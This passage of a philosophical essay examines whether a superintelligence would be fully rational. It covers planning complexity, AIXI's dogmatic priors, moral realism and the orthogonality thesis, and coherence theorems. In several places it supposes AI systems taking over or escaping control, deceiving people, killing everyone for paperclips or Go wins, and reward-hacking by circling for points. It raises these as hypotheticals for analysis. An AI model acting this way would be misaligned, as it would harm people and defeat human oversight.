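The same trade-off can make an agent weak in a whole domain. Suppose a machine in a harbour has room for a detailed program about wind and a crude one about tides, or the reverse. A detailed program gets 90% of decisions right and a crude one 60%. If 95% of the decisions concern wind, the machine gets 88.5% right overall with the detailed wind program and 61.5% with the other arrangement. The best agent this machine can run therefore remains poor at decisions about tides. This agent is partially rational in the sense of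 Bostrom's remark.

### How hard planning is

A larger machine would have room for both detailed programs. But for some problems, including planning, the computation required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that more hardware hardly helps.

If an agent can always see what state the world is in, planning is fairly easy. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, note that when the numbers of states, actions and steps to plan for are all at most *K*, the computation required grows no faster than *K*⁴. For *K* = 100, that is roughly a hundred million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

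But agents usually see only part of what matters. A parent deciding when to feed a baby can't observe hunger directly and has to infer it from fussiness and the time since the last feed. When an agent can't tell from one observation what state the world is in, the best action may depend on everything it has done and observed so far. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over a trillion possible histories after twenty steps.

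Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning of this kind, for a fixed number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for planning would provide a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists assume that no such method exists. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, even after unlimited preparation, an agent probably couldn't act optimally with a reasonable amount of computation and memory at each step.

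Planning remains hard in general even when a nearly optimal plan is good enough. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) reports that getting within a fixed margin of the best achievable result is also PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

When there is no limit on the number of steps, we no longer need an assumption about fast methods. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can always tell whether some plan has a better than, say, 50% chance of success. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that this is true even for an agent that observes nothing and only carries out a list of actions. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains why even an approximate answer can be impossible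 to compute. An algorithm that could estimate the best long-run average reward for such an agent could also tell whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

An agent that cares less about later rewards can avoid undecidability by ignoring the distant future. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the twentieth step is worth about a millionth of the total. But the agent must still plan the first twenty steps, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for a fixed number of steps is hard as that number grows.

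The strongest support for this view still comes from undecidability. An agent can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but if no physical device can compute what an ideal computer can't, then every physical agent will get some planning problems wrong or never finish them.

### Unlimited computation is not enough

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent might be fully rational, but no computer could run AIXI exactly.

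At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial beliefs, called its "prior", give some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate. An environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates its beliefs correctly after every observation and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

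The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice of language matters little, because switching languages changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such guarantee for AIXI, which also chooses actions.

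They did this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". The prior gives a weight of 1/(1 + ε) to an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect, as long as AIXI follows the policy. If AIXI ever departs from the policy, the reward in this environment falls to zero forever. AIXI's ordinary beliefs get the remaining weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

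Departing from the policy then earns nothing in the dogmatic environment and at most 1 under the ordinary beliefs, so AIXI expects at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, from departing. If it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, it will follow the policy. Experience never leads it to depart, because the dogmatic environment and the ordinary beliefs lead to the same predictions as long as it follows the policy.

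The results can be absurd. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right. It will follow the policy and score a third, though it could score a half by tossing a coin. One of Leike and Hutter's corollaries is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

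AIXI's preferences are perfectly coherent, and it chooses the best means given its beliefs, like the woman who mistook petrol for gin. She would discover her mistake at the first sip, but AIXI avoids the experiment that would reveal its own. AIXI fails at prediction, which Bostrom counts as part of intelligence.

The example is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that a capable agent will repair itself. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior finds no flaw to repair, because it expects testing the dogma to be the worst thing it could do. Someone who knew its prior and knew that another action would yield more reward could predict its mistake every time.

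Leike and Hutter built these priors to make AIXI fail, and they consider the languages behind them unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to exclude such languages. A simple dogma would pass even a test requiring that its language and some standard language be able to imitate each other with short programs. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic language needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the standard one, and the standard language needs little more than a description of the favoured policy to imitate the dogmatic one. A real agent gets its starting assumptions from evolution, training or its designers. These would tend to remove a dogma that did harm in the situations they covered, but could leave one that did harm only elsewhere.

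AIXI could also escape by trying things that its beliefs advise against. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. But an agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent called BayesExp, which comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run whatever its prior, but has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

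Later work has made AIXI more general, but it still depends on a prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from agents that maximise reward to agents with a much wider range of goals. This extension involves another choice that mathematics doesn't settle. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions because their programs produce no further output. One can treat this as a chance that the agent dies, or as a gap in the hypothesis that implies nothing about the agent's fate.

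How an agent interprets a stop in the predictions can reverse its decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A perilous action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If a stop means death, always taking the perilous action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If the agent instead ignores the stops and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, always taking the perilous action is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the stops tend to match a real chance of death.

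### Hard problems in an orderly world

The complexity results concern the worst case, and an agent may rarely meet it. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. It is also hard in the worst case, and even thirty cities allow far too many routes to check one by one. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. They could do so because their methods rule out vast numbers of bad routes at once.

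Planning also has easier cases. Dobson and colleagues consider problems in which one observation is enough to guess the state of the world with at least some fixed chance of being right, whatever the state is. Suppose that chance is 1/2. The planner never learns which guesses were right, but the chance that ten in a row were wrong is less than one in a thousand. It can therefore plan from a compact summary based on recent steps. The time needed to find a nearly optimal plan still grows faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than an exponential.

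An agent can sometimes turn a hard problem into an easier one. Parents can't change how a baby's hunger develops, but they can measure how much milk it drinks. A superintelligence could similarly buy better instruments, or avoid plans whose success depends on things it can't observe. So we can infer little from the worst-case theorems about how often such an agent would err in practice.

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to set a more sweeping limit. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely. A similar idea applies to prediction. There are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses, which makes 24 tosses to predict. Someone who always expects the last result to repeat will get 12 right, and so will someone who always expects it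 to change, because after any beginning, half of the possible sequences continue with heads and half with tails.

This average gives worlds with no pattern at all the same weight as patterned worlds like ours. If the theorem described our world, people who learned from experience would do no better than people who did the opposite of what experience suggested. The theorem also applies equally to humans, so it gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would have weaknesses people lack.

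Leike and Hutter proved a related result that doesn't rely on averaging over environments. For any policy, they construct an environment that rewards it forever and punishes a rival policy once the two act differently. So no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. AIXI avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by giving more weight to simple environments, but its success then depends on how it weights them. These theorems support the modest conclusion that every agent has to make assumptions about the world and will do badly in a world that violates them.

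### Could people find the errors?

Yudkowsky and the theorists of bounded rationality agree that some shortfall in rationality is certain, but this doesn't establish whether people could find or use it. The theorems prove that errors exist without showing where they are. People are physical agents too, and they will usually be unable to solve a problem that takes more computation than a superintelligence has available.

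A person may do better than a superintelligence on a question if the person has had longer to think about it. Suppose a man spends a month computing a remote digit of pi and finds that it is a 7. He then gives a superintelligence one second to say how likely the digit is to be a 7, and it answers 10%. The man knows that this is too low, so in Yudkowsky's terms the superintelligence is not epistemically efficient relative to him about that digit. But he will find it hard to profit, because the superintelligence knows that it hasn't computed the digit and can refuse to bet with someone who may have.

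Mathematicians have shown that a reasoner with limited computation can have some general protection of this kind. Levine describes "logical induction", a method that assigns a price to each mathematical statement, as if it were a share, and revises the prices as proofs come in. No trader who works in polynomial time and limits his risk can make an unlimited profit from these prices. He can still make a limited profit, which might be large, so the guarantee doesn't rule out every serious mistake.

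People seem more likely to be able to predict errors that remain because they aren't worth fixing. An experienced harbour master could predict some of the mistakes of the machine with the crude tide program. But a superintelligence with far more computing power could probably work out whatever he does, unless his skill depends on experience it can't get. A shortage of computation therefore gives little reason to expect errors that people could predict. Such errors are more likely to come from how the agent was built, or from an assumption it never has reason to test.

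## The view that full rationality also governs which ends to have

Some philosophers think that an agent able to reason well about everything would also reason well about what to want. On this view, a superintelligence that turned the planet into paperclips would have failed to see what most people can see, that paperclips aren't worth it. Its planning might be flawless, but it would reason badly about which ends to have, and that defect could do more harm than any number of errors about trivial facts, such as the digits of pi.

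### Why would reasoning stop at ethics?

The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives a simple version of the argument. If moral realism is correct, some things are worth pursuing whatever anybody thinks of them. A system far cleverer than John von Neumann should be able to find out which things those are, just as it could find out anything else. Defenders of orthogonality answer that the system might gain only instrumental rationality. The post replies that instrumental reasoning is one part of reasoning in general, and that there is no more reason to expect a mind good at only this part than to expect one that can reason about everything except black holes.

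The author also compares ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a mathematical fact, but a system that took over the world would have to know calculus. If it can learn such facts, it could presumably learn moral facts too. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share them, whatever the AI's designers want.

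The author thinks that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine a brilliant creationist, and a few exist, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. The post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it strange that an AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and "never once use all that learning to question its paperclip directive". Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. The author puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at nearly 50%.

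The argument needs three premises, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting another:

- Truth: there are truths about which ends are worth having, and they don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
- Knowledge: a superintelligence would come to know these truths.
- Motivation: knowing them would move the superintelligence to act on them.

### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a similar conclusion without explicitly assuming moral realism. They examine what they take to be the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different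 in each.

People who argue that a superintelligence would escape control imagine something like a human mind with more of every ability, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. People who argue for orthogonality mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that the agent never examines. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two claims, a conclusion that depends on both doesn't follow, just as we can't infer from "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" that rivers have something that lends money.

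The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so an agent with far more general intelligence should be able to do so too. A defender of orthogonality could say that the agent would be unable to reflect on its goals, that it could but never would, that it would reflect on them but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so anyone who thinks a superintelligence wouldn't needs a substantial new argument.

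Suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program that knows nothing beyond its board is no danger to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that more electricity would improve its play, which means looking beyond the problem its programmers set. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous AI would need the general's kind of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why an agent that could question so much would never question its final goal.

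Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a Go program. People who fear such a program suppose that it could decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or to kill everyone because that would improve its chances of winning. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

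The comparison with the general gives less support than intended to the view that full rationality also governs which ends to have. A general who gives up a battle to win the war changes an intermediate goal for the sake of one she keeps. The example doesn't show her questioning whether the war is worth winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, emphasizes this difference between intermediate and final goals. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and sometimes would. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since an AI's goals are what it acts to achieve. But he thinks it would rarely revise its final goals.

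A paperclip maximiser that considers caring about ecosystems instead needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

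Häggström answers that the Go program can consider a claim without coming to believe it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The program can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that it would be bad is false whenever the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the claim may well be true, but the program can believe it and still kill everyone, because it cares only about Go.

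Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal that no discovery about value would change, which his opponents deny. If the truth, knowledge and motivation premises all held, we could expect his paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out.

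Müller and Cannon are right that an agent capable of taking over the world could think about its goals. But to show that it would change them, they have to identify something it could discover that would give it a reason not to make paperclips. They therefore need the same three premises as the moral realist.

### Whether there are truths about ends

Parfit supported the truth premise with examples such as the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Sharon Street defended this man in 2009 by imagining his life in more detail. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes Street's character Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. To stop herself, she must plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the clinic, and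 her future self will remember every detail of the plot. Street found it tempting to describe Hortense as two agents at war in one body. We can criticise Hortense because her plans conflict, without appealing to any truth about which ends are worth having.

Street's other character, Indy, has no such conflict. An odd evolutionary history makes his psychology change every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk might be. He doesn't mind Tuesday's pain on any day, including Tuesday. Indy is coherent, and once we know the details he no longer seems irrational. If these were the only two ways to understand Parfit's example, it would not be a case of a coherent agent with irrational ends.

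In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell objects that pain doesn't make Indy suffer on Tuesdays, so he may just be avoiding suffering like everyone else. To test this, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday, and the Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

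Chappell's objection works against Indy, but someone who shares Street's outlook can still say that an agent who picks Tuesday is consistent, though very strange. Petersen mentions a harsher example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a "coherent Caligula" who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and reasons without error. Parfit's supporters will call this Caligula irrational, while Parfit's critics will call him only horrible, and more information about him would not resolve the disagreement.

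Anyone who rejects the truth premise can easily defend orthogonality, because there would be nothing to discover by reflecting on final goals. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn of human extinction could then mean only that it is bad according to their own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is highly sceptical of moral realism yet discusses ethics almost every day.

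Many specialists accept at least the moral part of the truth premise. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism. But moral truths might not favour human survival. Häggström points out that if the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert human brains into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

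### Whether a superintelligence would know them

AI systems already answer many moral questions well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have only a primitive understanding of morality. Its author asked a language model what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave the correct moral reasons.

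This is evidence that a system can learn what people consider wrong. It could learn that from what people write even if there were no moral truths, or if most people were mistaken about them. A model trained only on texts from ancient Rome would presumably defend slavery just as fluently. For the knowledge premise to hold, a superintelligence would also have to discover what is right even where its training material was wrong.

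In the discussion beneath *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, one reader argues that even moral realists should doubt this view. The reader compares all the beliefs a thinker could have to a giant spider's web, in which each cluster is a coherent and defensible set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands to some cluster, but nothing distinguishes the true cluster from a coherent false one, and where a thinker ends up depends on where it started. An agent that began by valuing only paperclips might reason its way to a coherent and defensible philosophy centered on paperclips. The post's author replies that reasoning can also reveal new truths, as well as make existing beliefs coherent. This seems right about mathematics, where a proof can compel someone who started with the opposite opinion, but it is less clear that ethics has anything like a proof.

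It is also unclear how moral truths could influence anyone's beliefs. Street and others have argued that evolution gave people moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Chappell thinks Parfit was mistaken to put so much effort into refuting this account (*on parfit on knowing what matters*, 2018). If moral facts have no effects, as Chappell and many other realists believe, the same worry arises whatever caused the beliefs, including an AI's training. Chappell still thinks that people can have moral knowledge, but realists who believe moral facts have no effects can't assume that training would steer an AI towards the moral truth.

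Dung discusses a more promising argument for the knowledge premise, which comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that the ability to respond to evidence may develop together with the ability to respond to what matters ethically. He points to psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, developers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. This would make a morally perceptive superintelligence likely, but not inevitable. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it is only about what is possible, but it would be much less worrying.

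### Whether knowing them would move the agent

Hume's view that nobody acts on beliefs without some desire directly challenges the motivation premise. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser could know every moral truth and have no use for any of them, except perhaps to predict what moral people will do.

Petersen presents Hume's reasoning as a dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must have had some standard by which the old goal fell short, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Häggström gave a similar answer when a biologist asked why a clever paperclip maximiser wouldn't switch to a worthier goal. He said that an AI that switched must have had a different goal from the beginning, something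 like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory and think that moral judgements motivate by themselves. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines *motivational internalism* as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is necessarily motivated, at least minimally, not to do it. *Externalism* is the view that someone can sincerely make that judgement without being motivated at all.

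Minimal motivation may not be enough, because a slight reluctance to kill would not stop a maximiser that wanted paperclips badly enough. Bostrom's point about overriding desires therefore denies the strong version of the motivation premise that the argument needs. His point that an intelligent agent might never hold the motivating beliefs denies the knowledge premise. He adds that the orthogonality thesis could also be true, even if Hume was wrong, if the agent were so alien that nothing in it worked like a belief or a desire. An ant colony, for example, finds food efficiently, though few people would say that it believes anything. A theory about how beliefs motivate wouldn't apply to such an agent, and neither would the two premises.

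*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* responds to the point about standing desires by arguing that people overcome strong instincts by reflecting on them. It claims that even an agent with a powerful urge to make paperclips would realise, once it had experienced pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about. But people who overcome an instinct usually have other desires that help them, such as a wish to be fair or healthy, and a maximiser that wants only paperclips has no other desires.

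Dung also argues that even a strong internalism that makes no exceptions for people who are depressed or irrational wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. He discusses amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that someone like this could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges stealing to be wrong when she says so. Perhaps she lacks the concept, or means only that stealing is what other people call wrong. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that its moral judgement was not sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting."

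Dung's argument makes it hard to defend the knowledge and motivation premises together, because the realist needs one kind of moral knowledge that intelligence guarantees and that also changes what an agent does. If answering moral questions correctly is enough for moral knowledge, a superintelligence may well have it, but that knowledge might not motivate it. The realist could instead define moral knowledge as including motivation, but would then need a reason to think that intelligence produces such knowledge.

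In the survey that Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism. He adds that moral realists seem more likely than others to be externalists. The published percentages don't show how many metaethicists hold both realism and internalism, which could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

People seem to change their final goals, which is some evidence against Hume. Dung suggests that a person's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. Hunger strikers make this doubtful, because they still feel hungry but act on something they consider more important. A realist expects a superintelligence to treat its urge to make paperclips the same way. Dung also makes a better suggestion, that an AI's goals might come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if a person's do not.

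Dung gives reinforcement learning as an example. Developers choose a numerical reward, and training makes the system better at obtaining it. They can train a sophisticated system to maximise almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this collects points. Dung concludes that skill and goals are largely independent in systems like these, but he leaves open whether developers could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence whichever reward they chose.

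*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to think that evolved intelligence is never separate from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Even if all intelligence were tied to values in this way, the values would be those of staying alive and doing well, which sharks also have. It wouldn't follow that an intelligent agent must care about anyone else.

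Denying orthogonality altogether has implausible consequences. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that if some goal could never go with high intelligence, then a society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient system with that goal, even under threat of destruction. A realist who accepts all three premises can reply that every such system would become intelligent enough to see that its goal was worthless, and would then abandon it. But the realist has to explain why no design could prevent this, however carefully its makers protected the goal.

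### Learning what one wants

Petersen also argues for a moral superintelligence, but his argument doesn't require moral facts that motivate by themselves. He starts from the claim, which Bostrom accepts in his 2014 book, that nobody can write out a complex goal in computer code. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips that are only 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when anyone tries to use them. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the agent would have to learn what its final goal was.

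People appear to reason about which goals to have all the time, though Hume's dilemma seems to rule this out. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, and readers think he has improved rather than merely changed. Petersen suggests that people learn their goals by making their aims, beliefs and plans fit together, while treating all of them as open to revision. Coherence gives them a standard for judging a goal but is too formal to be a goal itself, so it offers a way to avoid both halves of the dilemma.

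Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves, as Hortense fails to do. A software agent can copy or divide itself, so it would see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. Bostrom suggests that in such cases it may be more useful to count "teleological threads", or lines of continuing purpose, than individual agents. Petersen extends the thread backwards to include the agent's human designers. They wanted paperclips that hold paper together, so the agent would conclude that it should make useful ones, and useful paperclips require people with paper. The designers' goals are connected with other people's, so the agent would look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

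The backward step seems the weakest. An agent has a reason to make sure its successors share its goals, because they will act on those goals after it has gone, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Adults often know what their parents wanted them to become and choose something else. If the agent already wanted to do whatever its designers meant, their intentions would be good evidence about its goal, but then the designers would have solved most of the problem when they built it.

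Petersen also allows for an exception, since programmers might be able to specify a simple goal completely, for instance by giving the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip. The agent would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says people "would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and if they were independent, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that figure.

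### When moral blindness would be a lack of intelligence

 

A maximiser that couldn't foresee people objecting to being turned into paperclips would be bad at prediction, and so less intelligent in Bostrom's sense. But an agent can predict people's moral reactions perfectly without knowing whether those reactions are right.

Suppose that a maximiser has this ability and still fails to grasp that killing is wrong. If moral facts have no effects, this failure never spoils a prediction or a plan, whereas errors in calculus would make its factories fall down and leave it with fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation removes errors doesn't help here either, because the agent loses nothing it values by missing moral facts. The comparison with mathematics may show that moral truths exist and that a mind could know them, but it doesn't show that an agent needs to know them to be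 good at getting what it wants.

Moral blindness would count as a shortfall in this kind of intelligence if one of the following were true:

- Moral facts help to explain events. Some realists think, for example, that injustice can cause a revolution. An agent that couldn't recognise injustice might then predict revolutions badly, unless it could do just as well by looking at wages, hunger and what people say about their rulers.
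- Railton is right that moral and other abilities develop together. The blindness would then be a sign of weaknesses elsewhere, and those weaknesses would make the agent less capable.
- The agent's own final goal refers to morality. An agent that wants above all to do what is right, and is wrong about what that is, will choose bad means to its own end.

Someone could instead use "intelligence" more broadly, as Müller and Cannon do, and count ethics as one of the domains in which a general intelligence must excel. If there are moral truths, moral blindness would then be a lack of intelligence by definition. But an agent that was blind only in this domain could still be a superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition allows exceptions.

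If Parfit is right, a paperclip maximiser that knows killing is wrong and doesn't care is less than fully rational. But more skill at prediction or planning would only help it make more paperclips.

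## Does the pressure to avoid losses make an agent coherent?

Yudkowsky expects optimisation to make an agent coherent because incoherent preferences lead to losses, such as the traveller's $150 in taxi fares. People who argue this way often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that an agent will sometimes choose a dominated course of action unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, because none of the cited results proves this. If he is right, a superintelligence could avoid every sure loss and still have preferences that no utility function describes.

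Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which preferences a utility function can describe, but their theorem doesn't involve losses. The bookmaker argument does, but it restricts an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, since it compares rules for acting by how well they do. But Wald assumed that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so his theorem can't show that an agent needs such preferences. Thornley thinks Omohundro also overlooked completeness in his version of the argument.

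### A gap in an agent's preferences

Thornley argues that the completeness axiom is not trivial, even though an agent always has to choose something, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who can take either of two piles of ten dollar bills is indifferent, so adding a dollar to either pile would make him prefer that pile. A man who can have either a Fabergé egg or his long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make him prefer it to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can describe it, because the function would have to give the album, the egg, and the egg with the dollar the same utility, yet the man prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

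Gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. The man prefers the egg with $100 (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. He starts with A+. A dealer offers him B for it, and since he doesn't prefer A+ to B, he may agree. The dealer then offers him A for B, and he may agree again. If he makes both trades, he ends up with the egg but not the $100, though he could have kept both.

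The traveller went round the circle because he wanted each taxi ride. The man with the album, however, could refuse either trade without acting against any preference. Thornley suggests that agents like him never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The man started with A+ and turned it down when he took the album. A is worse than A+, so under this policy he keeps the album, which he doesn't consider worse than A+.

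This policy would be a poor one if it sometimes made an agent take an option it liked less than another on offer. That can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the policy forbids X because the agent has already turned down T, which it prefers to X. If the agent prefers X to Y, then by transitivity it also prefers T to Y, so the policy forbids Y too.

The policy might still forbid everything on offer. The man could give up A+ for the album, lose the album in a fire, and find that the dealer has only A left. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan for them. A man who foresaw the fire would have kept A+. One who didn't would lose out because of his ignorance, not his preferences.

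In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. If an agent had circular preferences, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the circle. If it had no preference between two things, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, since the agent would have no reason to object. He thought these two arguments, together with Wald's theorem, made at least one coherence theorem.

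Thornley answered that an agent with his policy *would* object to the swap that completed the circle. He also pointed out that the penny trades rule out only circular preferences, but transitivity requires more. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, its preferences are neither circular nor transitive. Another reader tried to exploit this agent by first offering it a choice between A and C. It might take C, then pay a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A, ending up with A minus two cents. Thornley replied that an agent that looked ahead would foresee this outcome and choose A. He accepted that a similar trick works on an agent that is indifferent between A and C.

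Yudkowsky also compared agents with gaps to rocks. Nobody can exploit a rock, but only because it wants nothing, and he asked for a concrete case of something powerful that was incoherent without being dominated. Thornley replied that however powerful an agent was, it could still have a gap between options like the egg and the album. That seems enough to show that such an agent is logically possible, but it doesn't show much about how the agent would behave. Thornley agreed that an agent with just one gap would be very close to a maximiser of expected utility, but he thought that one with many gaps might behave quite differently.

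Thornley's argument removes one reason to expect complete preferences, but his agent must instead remember what it turned down and look ahead. A designer might find it simpler to build an agent that ranks all its options.

### From avoiding exploitation to predicting behaviour

Completeness is only one of the four axioms. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the argument for all of them, which he divided into three premises:

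- Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: if people knew that an AI acted as if it maximised expected utility, they could make useful predictions about it.

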